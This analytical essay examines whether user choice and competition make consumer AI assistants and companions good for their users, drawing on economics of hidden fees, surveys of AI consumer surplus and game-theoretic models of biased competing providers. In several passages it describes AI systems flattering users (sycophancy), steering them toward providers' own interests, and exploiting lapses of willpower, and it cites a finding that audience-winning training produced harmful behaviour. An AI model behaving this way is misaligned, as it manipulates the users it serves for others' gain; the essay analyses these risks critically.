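# Whether user choice makes companies' AI products reliably good for their users

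## What user choice is supposed to do, and what it requires

Consumer AI products are the assistants, companions and agents that individuals use directly. An assistant such as ChatGPT answers questions and drafts text, a companion acts as a friend or partner in conversation, and an agent carries out tasks, such as booking a trip, with little supervision. Some charge a subscription, some are free, and some make money from advertising. Users can usually choose a rival product instead. When companies deploy AI to make money, does that freedom to choose make their products reliably good for users?

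One view is that user choice mostly does make AI products good for their users, by the same mechanism as in other markets. Matthew Barnett argued in his 2024 essay *AI values will be shaped by a variety of forces* that companies usually cater to what their customers want, and that those that don't generally lose out to companies that do. He expected this pressure, together with regulation, to shape AI systems more than their developers' values do, though he conceded that a very concentrated industry would weaken it. Those who disagree compare consumer AI with payday loans and credit cards, which have stayed profitable in competitive markets partly because some customers misunderstand them. Both sides accept that companies respond to customers, but they differ over what customers can see, what they want, what they can do about it, and which of them a company needs to keep.

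### What counts as good for the user

"Good" can mean at least three things here. A product is good on average if its users' total gains exceed their total losses. Suppose an assistant leaves 80 of every 100 users better off by ten units and the other 20 worse off by fifteen. The average user gains five units, but one user in five would have done better without it. A product is good for nearly everyone only if it leaves a very small share of users worse off, though one per cent of a billion users is still ten million people. To be reliably good, a product has to be good for nearly everyone and stay so through new models, prices and ways of earning revenue, because something corrects the company when its product stops meeting that standard. Decent developers or luck can make an assistant good for nearly everyone this year, but reliability needs a corrective mechanism, and user choice is the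 proposed one.

Someone also has to judge what is good for a user. The user is the obvious judge, but people want different things at different moments. David Currie, then chairman of the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, gave an everyday example in a 2015 lecture, *David Currie speaks about the CMA experience of behavioural economics*, when he said that we will definitely give up smoking and drinking, but tomorrow. A reflective preference is what a person would choose when informed and after thought, rather than in the moment. Someone who talks to an AI companion until two in the morning, and at breakfast wishes they had slept, has had both kinds of preference within a few hours.

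Users' reflective preferences are a better measure of what is good for them than an expert's opinion of how they ought to live. If a user would still prefer an amusing assistant to one that helps them improve after thinking about it, then the amusing one is good for that user. But nobody can observe reflective preferences directly. Usage records capture choices made in the moment, and what people report afterwards depends on what they remember and how much they know about the alternatives.

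However well user choice works for users, it can't correct harm to other people, which has to be dealt with by other means, such as law. If an assistant writes convincing fake reviews for a restaurant owner, the owner gets what they asked for, but this harms diners and rival restaurants, who have no say in which assistant the owner uses. User choice may even reward the company whose assistant writes the most convincing fakes.

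### How user selection works

User selection is the process by which users keep products that work for them and drop others, which rewards some companies and punishes others. It begins when a company releases or changes a product. People try it, compare it with what they had hoped for and with other products they have used, and then keep using it, use it less or leave. The company's usage and revenue rise or fall as a result. Managers who notice this and identify the cause correctly then change the product. If they get the cause wrong, the company shrinks and rivals with better products replace it. This replacement works even if no manager understands why the users left.

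The economist Phillip Nelson wrote down the arithmetic behind the reward. In the simple case where average cost is constant, Nelson, in *Advertising as Information* (1974), expressed a seller's profit as

profit = (P − AC) × I + (P − AC) × R − A

where P is the price, AC the average cost of production, I the number of initial sales, R the number of repeat sales and A the cost of advertising. A false promise may raise I. It lowers R once buyers find out. So if honesty costs the seller nothing in first sales, the seller makes more money by being honest. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, isolated the same force by leaving the courts out of their analysis altogether, so that only the threat of ending the business relationship makes anyone keep a promise. A monthly subscription comes close to this. So does a free assistant that carries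 advertising, if P stands for what advertisers pay per use.

The argument depends mainly on R, the assumption that people come back because the product did them good. People can also come back for other reasons. The textbook chapter *Asymmetric Information* separates the demand curve, which shows what buyers will pay, from the marginal benefit curve, which shows what the purchase is worth to them. The two curves differ when buyers are misinformed. As a hypothetical example, a user who pays $20 a month for advice worth $12 loses $8 every month, but the company's accounts record the same $20 they would for a satisfied customer.

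Unhappy users can also complain. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called taking one's business elsewhere "exit" and complaining in the hope of a change "voice". For an AI product, voice ranges from a thumbs-down on a single answer to a public campaign. Exit hurts the company more directly, but the company learns little from a cancelled subscription about what went wrong. Complaints provide that information but are easier to ignore. Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice, because the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and the company then loses its best critics.

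### The four conditions

User choice makes products good for users only if users can tell what helps them, they prefer it, they can leave for something better, and companies gain by serving them. Competition authorities use a similar but shorter list. *Behavioural economics and its impact on competition*, a study by Oxera for the Dutch authority, divides the consumer's part into three stages: access to information, assessment of it, and action. The first two stages correspond to telling what helps, and the third corresponds to leaving. Preference is a separate condition because a user can know which product is better for them and still want the other one. The company's gain is also separate because a company can lose customers without losing money.

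How well users can judge a product depends on which of its qualities they are judging. Nelson distinguished search qualities, such as the style of a dress, which a buyer can inspect before buying, from experience qualities, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna, which a buyer can judge only by using the product. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which are expensive to judge even after purchase. Repairs are the standard example. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, observe that customers still worry after a repair is done and paid for that some of the work was unnecessary.

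An AI assistant has qualities of all three kinds. Its monthly price is a search quality. How much its drafts sound like the person who will sign them is an experience quality, which the user can judge after a week. The soundness of its advice about a pension or a failing marriage is a credence quality, because a user who follows the advice never sees how the other course would have turned out. Economists classify a product by the qualities that matter most in it, so the same assistant can be an experience good for someone who wants help with email and a credence good for someone who wants medical advice.

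A company has stronger reasons to improve what users can check than what they can't, so it may spend money on tone and speed that it could have spent on accuracy. Adding competitors does not necessarily change this. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) models a competitive market whose customers cannot assess the service they need before or after buying it, and proves that the model has no equilibrium free of fraud. The result applies only partly to AI. A dishonest mechanic profits by selling the repair he diagnosed, whereas a company that charges a flat subscription for its assistant earns nothing extra from bad advice. But the customers are equally unable to judge what they are told, which weakens the penalty for careless advice. Time and outside help can make judging easier. A tax audit can later show whether tax advice was right, and independent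 testers can check answers that no single user could.

The condition that users prefer what helps them can fail even when nothing is hidden from them. A student may know that she would learn more from an assistant that makes her work through a proof than from one that gives her the answer, and still use the second one the night before a deadline. Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user more than the facts warrant, raises the same problem but is harder to notice. In both cases user selection still works, but it favors what users prefer in the moment.

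A user who can tell which product is better, and prefers it, still has to switch to it. The switching cost is whatever the user loses in money, time, stored data or attachment by changing providers. A user might lose two years of saved conversations with an assistant, or what they experience as a relationship with a companion. Multihoming, the use of two or more competing services at the same time, lowers this barrier because someone who already uses two assistants can compare their answers to the same question and shift work from one to the other without formally leaving either. Some people will not switch even when they would lose little by it, and Currie pointed out that enough such customers can give a company market power over them even if it has many rivals.

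Users must also have a better product to switch to. Hirschman described a market in which every firm's product has the same fault. Disappointed customers move from firm to firm, each firm gains about as many as it loses, and none has a reason to fix the fault. Such a market would look highly competitive from outside.

Even when many users leave, a company will change its behavior only if their leaving reduces its earnings, and that depends on how it makes money. With a flat subscription, the most profitable user may be one who pays but seldom logs in, while with advertising it may be one who cannot stop using the product. The company's interests align with its users' when it earns more as they do better, for instance because they renew or recommend the product.

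### Informed and naive customers

Users differ in how well they meet these conditions, so it matters whether those who choose well protect those who do not. Informed customers foresee a product's hidden costs and their own future behaviour, and naive customers do not. Armstrong (2015), in *Search and Ripoff Externalities*, calls the two groups "savvy" and "non-savvy" and distinguishes two ways of being savvy. A customer may know the facts about prices and quality, or she may understand the game, including what she herself will want later. Someone who starts a free trial knowing the exact monthly price but wrongly expecting to cancel in time is savvy only in the first way. The distinction is important because an uninformed but rational customer stays out of a market that would leave her worse off on average, while one who misjudges herself may enter it and lose.

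Armstrong sorts markets by what happens as the share of savvy customers grows. In some, everybody gets a better deal, because sellers have to please the savvy and offer the same terms to all. In others, everybody gets a worse deal, because fewer non-savvy customers are left to pay the extra charges that subsidise a low headline price. In a third group, the two types of customer do not affect each other, often because some hold mistaken beliefs, and "competition delivers what each type of consumer thinks they want". Armstrong's example is a lucky charm for predicting lottery numbers. Savvy customers do not buy it, but this does not protect the customers who do.

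Even where informed customers protect the rest, adding companies can help one group at the other's expense. Armstrong analyzes a model in which sellers offer an identical product, some customers buy from the cheapest seller, and the others buy from a seller picked at random. A low price may win the customers who compare, while a high price earns more from those who don't. Prices fall for everyone if more customers compare. But if more sellers enter, each has a smaller chance of winning the customers who compare and relies more on the rest, so the expected price falls for customers who compare and rises for the others.

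### Why weak links multiply

In an invented example, a hundred people use an assistant that is harming them, and a better one exists. Sixty notice the harm, thirty of those sixty want the better product, and twenty of those thirty are able to leave. Eighty people therefore stay, even though a majority noticed the harm and most of those who wanted to leave could.

The shares multiply because each applies only to the people who got through the step before: 0.6 × 0.5 × ⅔ = 0.2. Even if 80 per cent of users got past each step, only about half would leave. This also limits what fixing a single step can achieve. If all thirty who want to leave could do so, thirty would leave instead of twenty, but the seventy who never noticed or never wanted to leave would still stay. The same fraction may not leave next year, because the eighty who stayed are the people who did not notice, did not mind or could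 not move.

Losing twenty users out of a hundred may still be enough to make the company respond. Suppose those twenty each pay $50 a month and the other eighty each pay $5. The twenty then bring in $1,000 of the company's $1,400 in monthly revenue, and it will work hard to win them back. They might instead matter because they write reviews that new customers read, or because they decide what their employers buy. But if they are heavy users on a flat price who cost more to serve than they pay, the company's profit rises when they leave.

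The informed-minority hypothesis in law and economics holds that a few careful customers discipline a company for the benefit of all. Currie rejected it for online terms and conditions, arguing that hardly anyone reads them and that those who do are not the customers companies are trying to attract. Users come across an assistant's faults more easily than a clause in a contract, so the hypothesis is more likely to hold for AI assistants. But it also requires the company to sell everyone the same product. If the harmful behaviour is in a model that all customers share, fixing it for the careful ones fixes it for everyone. If the assistant adapts to each user, or the company charges more for the better version, the careful customers can get an improvement that the others don't.

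## The case that choice and competition give users AI that serves them

Barnett argued that companies must give customers what they want or lose them. He was replying to people who expected the future of AI to depend mainly on the values of whichever team first builds artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Barnett doubted that any single system would stand out as the first. Market forces were already shaping commercial products such as GPT-4, and he saw no reason for that to stop as the products became more general. He concluded that people who want AI to turn out well should worry less about the moral character of leaders such as OpenAI's Sam Altman and more about the markets and institutions in which those leaders work.

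The argument has two limits besides market concentration. It assumes that developers can get AI systems to do what they intend, since a company can't give customers what they want if it can't control its product. It also concerns only what AI does for its users. Barnett expects people to use AI mainly for themselves, their families and their friends, because that is how they spend their income, and he warns that AI that serves its users well could still cause suffering to others, such as animals.

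Competition rewards companies for giving customers what they want, which may differ from what is good for them. Defenders of user choice therefore need a reason to think the two usually coincide.

### What users know about their own lives

Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* recounts John Stuart Mill's argument in *On Liberty* that each person has "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing those that can be possessed by anyone else" about their own life, while outsiders rely on general presumptions that are often wrong or do not fit the case. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a related argument for markets, that they draw on what people know about "the particular circumstances of time and place".

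A user who asks an assistant to rewrite a letter to her landlord knows what they last argued about and whether she plans to move out. The company may know only that most users prefer shorter drafts. If the company or a regulator picked one assistant for everyone, it would suit the average user and fit many others badly. When users choose for themselves, each can apply knowledge that nobody else has, and companies learn what suits users from which assistants they keep using.

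This argument is strongest for qualities that users can judge once they've used a product, such as the tone of a letter an AI writes to a user's landlord. The user's history with her landlord doesn't help her judge whether the letter gets tenancy law right.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has raised a different objection, which the Cosmos Institute essay describes and criticizes. An AI system might have better information than a person does about her spending patterns, medical history and recurring mistakes. Sunstein imagines a "Choice Engine" that steers her toward the choices she would make if well informed and unbiased, while leaving every option open. If such systems work, Mill's claim that the chooser knows best is weaker. But somebody still has to choose the engine. A system that can predict that a user's willpower will fail at ten in the evening could help her keep to her diet, or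 it could show her an ice cream advertisement at five to ten. Sunstein himself warns about self-interested designers.

Relying on such a system may also make users worse at choosing one. The Cosmos Institute essay argues that judgment weakens without practice, so people who let a helpful system decide for them are less able to notice when it stops helping. It cites Bastani and colleagues (2025), who found that high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48 per cent higher on practice assignments but 17 per cent lower on exams taken without it. A student who judged the tool by her practice scores would have had reason to keep using it. The experiment measured mathematical skill rather than skill at choosing products, so it supports the worry only by analogy.

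### Better or worse than what?

Even a user with perfect judgment can choose only among the alternatives she has, and the value of an AI product depends on those alternatives. Ben Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues that the effect of using a chatbot is the difference between what happens to the user and what would have happened otherwise, rather than a fixed property of the chatbot. Medical researchers test a new drug against the existing treatment for the same reason, since a drug that beats a placebo may still be worse than what patients already get.

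Tappin shows that whether a chatbot appears to help can depend on what it is compared with. In one experiment he describes, people spent fifteen minutes talking with GPT-3, talking with an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Talking with GPT-3 reduced loneliness about as much as talking with the stranger, while watching YouTube and sitting with one's thoughts did not reduce it. The chatbot therefore looks helpful compared with watching videos, but it might look harmful compared with seeing friends, which the study did not test.

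Research on how well AI informs people shows a similar pattern. People who used ChatGPT to look into crime rates and vaccine safety formed more accurate beliefs than people who looked nothing up, and did about as well as people who searched the internet. Comparisons with expert-written material gave mixed results. Most of this research used models that are now a year or two old, so the differences may now be larger or smaller.

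Some criticism of AI products looks weaker after this correction. Tappin discusses a study in *Science* which found that chatbots affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did, but the humans were advice columnists and strangers on Reddit. Someone who tells a chatbot about a quarrel with a colleague might otherwise have talked to a spouse, who may be at least as quick to take their side.

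Tappin's comparison is the right one for judging whether a product leaves its users better off. It doesn't show whether competition is working, because a flawed assistant can be better than no assistant and still much worse than one a company could have built. The alternatives also change as more people adopt AI. Tappin notes that the friend a user would once have called may now be busy with their own chatbot. The user's chatbot then has a larger advantage over the alternative, even though it hasn't improved.

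### What users say AI is worth to them

Economists have tried to estimate how much users gain from AI compared with having none. This gain, called consumer surplus, is the difference between the most a person would pay for something and its price. Company revenue is a poor guide to consumer surplus because most people pay little or nothing for AI assistants.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for one month in exchange for a payment. Each person saw a single amount, which the researchers drew at random from seven between $1 and $500. The share of people who refuse at each amount traces out a demand curve, and the area under the curve up to $500 gives the average payment that users would require. In March 2026 this was $124.50 a month, up from $98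 in July 2025. The researchers then multiplied by the number of adult users and by twelve months:

$124.50 × 115.33 million × 12 ≈ $172 billion a year

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, a web page that tracks the same measure, gives the newest total, $183 billion in July 2026. The value that each user placed on AI fell slightly between March and July, so the increase came from more users. Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated $97 billion for 2024, in an article that Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their figures with an estimated $14.2 billion in worldwide consumer revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft in 2025. By these estimates, users keep far more of the value than companies capture.

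Individual valuations varied widely around the average. In March 2026, half of users would have accepted about $11 to give up AI for a month, while 12 per cent refused even $500. Regular users valued AI far more than those who rarely used it.

The survey measures what users think AI is worth to them each month, so the total is right only if their errors average out to zero. If users overestimated the value by a quarter on average, the March figure would fall from $172 billion to about $138 billion. That is still a large gain, so moderate misjudgment would not change the conclusion that AI products are good for users on average.

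The survey provides much weaker evidence that AI products are good for nearly everyone. The lowest offer was $1, and the researchers' fitted curve assumes that every user places some positive value on AI. Someone whose life would improve if their chatbot vanished is therefore counted as a small gain instead of a loss. Someone who can't stop using an AI companion may refuse $500 to give it up and be counted among the people who benefit most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for "digital addiction" or the loss of expertise, and that hypothetical answers can differ from real choices.

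The question also covers all AI tools at once. A high answer shows that users prefer the current products to having none, which is Tappin's comparison, but it can't show whether competition has made those products as good as they could be.

### How rivals with different biases can serve a user

Barnett assumes that companies make money by pleasing their customers. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which every company instead wants to influence the user for its own purposes. In this model, competition can still serve the user if the companies' goals differ enough.

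In the model, a user must choose an action a, such as which drug to prescribe, without knowing the state of the world y, such as what is wrong with the patient. Her utility u(a, y), a number between 0 and 1, measures how well the action turns out for her. There are k AI providers, which have information she lacks. Provider i has its own utility U<sub>i</sub>(a, y), which also depends on her action. Each provider designs an assistant to talk to her and hopes to steer her toward actions the provider prefers.

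The market alignment condition requires that some weighted mix of the providers' goals come close to the user's goal. Formally, there must be weights w<sub>i</sub>, none of them negative and all adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action a and state y

| Σ w<sub>i</sub> U<sub>i</sub>(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε

The number ε is the largest remaining gap between the mix and the user's goal. The constant c raises or lowers all the values by the same amount, so it doesn't change which action is best. The proofs only require that suitable weights exist, so nobody needs to know the weights or calculate the average.

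Collina and colleagues illustrate the condition with AI medical assistants that drug companies sponsor. Each company wants patients to recover, but also wants doctors to prescribe its own drug. Suppose, using invented numbers, that drug A has a value of 0.6 for a certain patient and drug B 0.7, and that each company adds 0.2 to the value of its own drug.

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the doctor | 0.6 | 0.7 |
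| Value to the maker of A | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Value to the maker of B | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Average of the two makers | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Average minus 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The maker of A wants the doctor to prescribe the worse drug. But the average of the two companies' values is exactly 0.1 higher than the doctor's value for each drug, so setting c to −0.1 removes the difference. The condition holds with ε equal to zero, even though neither company shares the doctor's goal.

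Competition can then lead companies to offer honest assistants. Suppose the doctor uses an assistant from the maker of drug A that recommends drug A for everyone. The maker of drug B would gain by offering her an honest assistant, because it would recommend drug B whenever drug B is better, and her current assistant never does. She would prefer the honest assistant and switch to it. If she were using a one-sided assistant from the maker of drug B, the maker of drug A would have the same reason to offer an honest one.

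### What the theorems guarantee

The result closest to a consumer market concerns a user who evaluates every provider and then picks one. Each provider first commits to how its assistant will behave. The user works out how well she would do with each assistant on average, over all the decisions she expects to face, and uses only the best. Collina and colleagues prove that in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no provider can do better by changing only its own assistant, she does almost as well as she would with a perfectly aligned provider. If V* is her expected utility with the perfectly aligned provider and V her expected utility in equilibrium, then

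V ≥ V* − 2ε

The proof works by contradiction and follows the same logic as the drug example. Suppose V were more than 2ε below V*. Then any provider could win the user by switching to the assistant that a perfectly aligned provider would offer. In equilibrium no provider gains from changing its assistant, so this switch would not raise any provider's utility. It would not raise the weighted average of their utilities either. But the market alignment condition puts that average within ε of u − c. The average after the switch is therefore at least V* − c − ε, and the average before it is at most V − c + ε. Putting these together gives

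V* − c − ε ≤ V − c + ε

The constant c cancels, so V is at least V* − 2ε. If ε is 0.05, for example, the user loses at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The paper's other two results concern a user who consults all the providers before each decision. In the simpler result, she again gets at least V* − 2ε if a perfectly aligned assistant could lead her to the best action given everything she and the providers know. The proof needs this extra assumption because the outcome must be the same whichever provider becomes honest.

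The remaining theorem allows for a user who makes mistakes. She reports her beliefs honestly during the conversation, then chooses at random, picking action a with probability proportional to exp(λμ<sub>a</sub>). Here μ<sub>a</sub> is her estimate of the action's value, and λ measures how strongly she favors actions that look better. With n possible actions, this randomness lowers the expected value of her choice by at most log(n)/λ. The theorem also assumes that her information and the providers' information overlap, so that learning one makes the other less useful. Under these assumptions, she ends up close to the best result that anyone could achieve with all the information.

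How close depends partly on how long the conversation lasts, and the guarantee is very weak at any practical length. For a choice between two actions, reducing the bound on her estimation error to 0.1 with 90 per cent probability would take about sixty trillion rounds, according to the paper's formulas. Real conversations may reach agreement much faster than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

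Collina and colleagues also give an example in which a judge benefits from hearing opposed sides only if each side responds to what the other is doing. The judge believes that a defendant is guilty with probability two-thirds, and gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. A prosecutor prefers convictions, a defense lawyer prefers acquittals, and their utilities add up to the judge's. If each ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defense lawyer reports every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones as innocent, which is just accurate enough to make the judge acquit whenever the lawyer reports "innocent". A third of all verdicts are then wrong, and the judge gets 5/3 on average instead of 2.

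### Whether real AI models satisfy the condition

The theorems are useful only to the extent that their condition holds, so Collina and colleagues tested whether mixtures of AI models come closer to a person's views than any single model does. One test used 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. The "user" was a language model told to judge each scenario as an ordinary person would. The "providers" were 100 copies of the same model, each given a differently worded version of that instruction. The best weighted mix of the 100 had an average squared error about 52 per cent lower than the best single copy's.

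A second test used real people's film ratings instead of a simulated user. It had 100 variants of a model predict average ratings from the MovieLens dataset, and the best weighted average of the variants cut the squared error by about 71 per cent. The third test used OpinionQA, which contains the answers of Americans and nine language models to survey questions on subjects such as gender, race and climate. The best mix of models again matched individual people better than the best single model did.

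These tests show that mixing helps, but they don't show that the remaining gap is small enough for the theorems to be useful. The theorems depend on the largest gap across all actions and states, while the tests measure an average. The tests also use models' answers, whereas the condition concerns what providers want users to do. A company's model might rate films as the public does even if the company wants people to watch the films it sells. To test the condition directly, researchers would have to measure the commercial interests of OpenAI, Google and their rivals.

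Collina and colleagues suggest another way the condition could come true. If each provider tries to match the user's goal and misses by a random amount, the errors will cancel out when there are enough providers. Their formula for how many are enough is

k > [ln(2 × actions × states) − ln δ] / (2ε²)

where δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With five actions, ten states, a 5 per cent chance of failure and ε at 0.1, about 380 providers would be enough. Consumers choose among far fewer major providers than that, so random errors alone give little assurance. Opposed commercial interests, as in the drug example, can satisfy the condition with only two.

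The researchers also simulated the game in which the user picks one provider, using five or six providers and small tables of invented or film-based utilities. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and usually better. In most cases, adding a second provider significantly improved the user's outcome. This is encouraging for markets with few competitors, though the simulated user still evaluated every provider perfectly.

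More choice can leave users worse off on average, even when they choose perfectly. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) studies platforms that pick models from a shared pool to win users. In its example, there are two equally large groups of users. One model scores 0.90 with the first group and 0.35 with the second, while another scores 0.85 and 0.80. Each platform adopts a different model, each group uses the platform it prefers, and average welfare is 0.85. When a strong all-round model joins the pool, both platforms switch to it and average welfare falls to 0.84. The loss is small, but adding an option caused it, and neither platform has a reason to bring the specialized model back.

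### Many users with different preferences

A market has many users who want different things, so an assistant that suits one may not suit another. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) extend the model to this case in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*. They compare providers that can offer each user a different assistant, for instance by remembering past conversations, with providers that must offer everyone the same one.

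Nearly the same guarantee holds when providers personalize their assistants. Each provider's utility must be a sum of separate parts, one for each user's action, and some weighted mix of the providers' parts for a given user must come close to that user's own goal. Every user then does nearly as well as she would with a perfectly aligned assistant that has the information all the providers share. If she did worse, some provider would gain by offering her a better assistant, and could do so without changing anyone else's. The guarantee still holds for existing users when new users with unusual preferences join.

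When everyone gets the same assistant, that condition can allow a very bad outcome. Collina and colleagues construct a market with two providers and two users who need the same information. Each provider would like one of the users to be informed, but cares more about keeping the other uninformed. Neither provider can inform one user without informing both, so each prefers to inform neither, and the users learn nothing. A stronger condition prevents this. It requires that each provider's utility be close to a weighted sum of the users' utilities, so that the provider does better when users do better, and that a single assistant be best for all users.

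Tests with OpinionQA, this time treating demographic groups as users, favor the personalized case. Mixtures of models came close to the groups' opinions, though closer for some groups than others. The stronger condition was harder to satisfy, with fitting errors roughly 30 to 40 per cent larger.

This result seems to conflict with the informed-minority hypothesis, which depends on everyone getting the same product, but the two differ in how well they assume users can judge assistants. In the model of Collina and colleagues, every user evaluates assistants correctly, so nobody needs better-informed users to protect them, and personalization lets companies compete for each person separately. Personalization therefore helps users who judge well but may harm those who don't.

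### Where the guarantee can fail

The selection theorem assumes that a user can calculate how well every assistant would serve her across all her future decisions. No real user can do this, but small errors do limited damage. Suppose her estimate of each assistant's value is wrong by at most η. An honest assistant that is more than 2η better than her current one will still look better to her, so a provider can still win her by offering it. The rest of the proof works as before, and she loses at most the larger of 2ε and 2η. Collina and colleagues do not prove this extension, but it follows from their argument.

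η may be close to zero for a task such as drafting emails, but it could be large for credence qualities such as the soundness of medical advice. The user may pick a worse assistant if she overrates it more than a better one, for example because it sounds more confident. Overrating every assistant by the same amount would not change her choice.

The theorems also assume that providers commit to fixed behavior before users choose. Collina and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that training a model takes a lot of time and money, so a released model stays the same for a while. But a company can change the model's instructions, add advertising or replace the model while a subscription continues. If leaving is difficult, the company could attract users with an honest assistant and then make it worse. Collina and colleagues accept that AI agents that change over time may need a different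 theoretical model, one that doesn't assume commitment. Competition might still help in some settings without commitment. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) analyzes rival senders who may misreport what they know, and derives a condition under which competition still benefits the recipient.

The most serious difficulty is a bias that all providers share. Averaging removes biases that point in different directions, but it can't remove one that points the same way for everyone. Collina and colleagues do not work through this case, but two lines of algebra are enough to show it. Let each provider's utility consist of the user's utility u, a bias of its own b<sub>i</sub>, and a shared bias s, and suppose that the separate biases cancel perfectly, so that Σ w<sub>i</sub> b<sub>i</sub>(a, y) = 0. Then

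U<sub>i</sub>(a, y) = u(a, y) + b<sub>i</sub>(a, y) + s(a, y)

Σ w<sub>i</sub> U<sub>i</sub>(a, y) + c − u(a, y) = s(a, y) + c

Adding more providers doesn't reduce the shared bias. The constant c shifts that bias by the same amount for every action, so it can't remove the differences between actions. With these weights, ε is therefore at least half the difference between the largest and smallest values of s. Other weights would help only if some provider's own bias worked against the shared one. Suppose every provider gains 0.2 when the user keeps chatting and nothing when she closes the app. Then ε is at least 0.1, and she could lose as much as 0.2 without contradicting the theorem.

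Such a loss can occur in the model. If all providers have the same goal, u + s, each can offer the assistant that serves it best, and none has any reason to change. The user then gets what a monopolist would have given her. In another equilibrium, all providers are honest, because a provider that became dishonest alone would lose her. But if providers start out dishonest, none gains by becoming honest.

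Real AI models seem to share biases. In the MovieLens test, a simple average of the 100 model variants predicted people's ratings worse than the best single variant. Averaging would have removed most of the error if the variants' errors had been independent, so they probably erred in the same direction. This is unsurprising for versions of one model, but Wei and colleagues also point to evidence that models from different developers are becoming more alike. Competition may even create a shared bias, since *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports that training models to win over simulated audiences produced harmful behavior as a by-product.

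In the model, providers care only about what the user does and gain nothing from being chosen. Real companies earn money from their customers, so one that removed a bias it shared with its rivals could take users from all of them, as Barnett would expect. That would happen only if users noticed and disliked the bias, and if the new customers were worth more to the company than the bias was. Sycophancy could therefore survive competition if users prefer assistants that flatter them.

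## How financial products profit from customers who misunderstand them

Consumer credit is a good test of whether rivals win customers away from harmful products, because many lenders compete and economists have detailed records of what customers pay. Some harmful features survive this competition because customers who learn about them gain nothing by switching to an honest rival.

### Why an honest rival can fail

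A hidden charge is a cost that some customers overlook when they choose. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) gives bank accounts and printers as examples of products with such charges. In one British survey, about half the respondents had no idea what their own bank charged for common services. Only 3 per cent of printer owners said they knew the cost of printing when they bought the machine, although the ink costs about ten times as much as the printer over its life.

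Hidden charges would not last if every customer reasoned carefully. A careful customer who can't find a bank's fee assumes it is high, since a bank with a low fee would advertise it. The bank with the lowest fee therefore gains by publishing it, then the bank with the next lowest does, and so on until every fee is public. Gabaix and Laibson add naive customers, who don't think about the fee unless someone draws their attention to it.

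Suppose a credit card costs 100 to supply and carries a fee of 30 for paying late. Naive customers, who make up 60 per cent of the total, don't foresee the fee and end up paying it. The other 40 per cent are informed and avoid it, which takes some trouble that they value at 5. The fee brings in an average of 18 per customer, and competing companies use that money to cut the headline price until they only break even:

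headline price = 100 − 0.6 × 30 = 82

A rival now offers an honest card with no fee. It has to charge 100 to cover its costs.

| | Card with the hidden fee | Honest card |
|---|---|---|
| Headline price | 82 | 100 |
| Total for a naive customer | 112 | 100 |
| Total for an informed customer, including the trouble of avoiding the fee | 87 | 100 |

A naive customer would save 12 by switching to the rival's card, but she sees only that her current card costs 82 and the rival's costs 100. The rival could advertise the hidden fee to her, but once she understands it, her best choice is to keep the cheaper card and avoid the fee by paying on time. The rival's card, which has no hidden fee, therefore attracts no customers, even if the advertising is free.

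Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". The company that charges the hidden fee has no reason to explain it either, since an informed customer pays 82 for a card that costs 100 to supply. The company would like to lose its informed customers, but it can't tell them apart from the others, and a higher headline price would drive both away.

The honest card fails because the discount that the fee pays for is larger than the trouble of avoiding the fee. If α is the share of naive customers, f the fee and e the cost of avoiding it, the hidden fee survives when

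α × f > e, or equivalently α > e / f

In the example, e / f is 5/30, or one-sixth, so companies keep the hidden fee unless more than five-sixths of customers are informed. If only 10 per cent were naive, the headline price would be 97. Avoiding the fee would take an informed customer another 5 worth of trouble, for a total of 102, so they would prefer the honest card. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, companies with so few naive customers disclose the fee and cut it until nobody bothers to avoid it.

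Adding more competitors wouldn't change these numbers, because the companies already earn no profit. The extra 12 they collect from each naive customer pays for the discount of 18 they give each informed one. Low profits therefore don't prove that companies treat their customers well. Some naive customers would have been better off without a card. For example, someone who values the card at 105 will buy it at 82 and end up paying 112.

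### Whether customers learn

Customers may learn to avoid a fee after paying it, and Gabaix and Laibson extend their model to allow for this. Suppose the card now gives customers twelve chances to incur the fee of 30, and avoiding it takes effort worth 5 each time. If naive customers learn after paying three times, the fee funds a discount of 0.6 × 30 × 3 = 54. A customer who avoids the fee all twelve times spends effort worth 60, which is more than the discount, so she would prefer a card with no hidden fee. If naive customers take six payments to learn, the discount rises to 108, which is more than the effort, and the hidden fee persists.

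Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that bank customers pay fewer such fees the longer they have held an account. They expect any particular hidden charge to fade over time, but new customers keep arriving, people forget, and companies invent new charges. In one of their examples, Chase offered to charge no interest on debt that customers transferred from another card. Chase applied each payment to the interest-free debt first, so new purchases kept collecting interest until the customer had repaid the whole transfer.

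### Borrowers who misjudge their self-control

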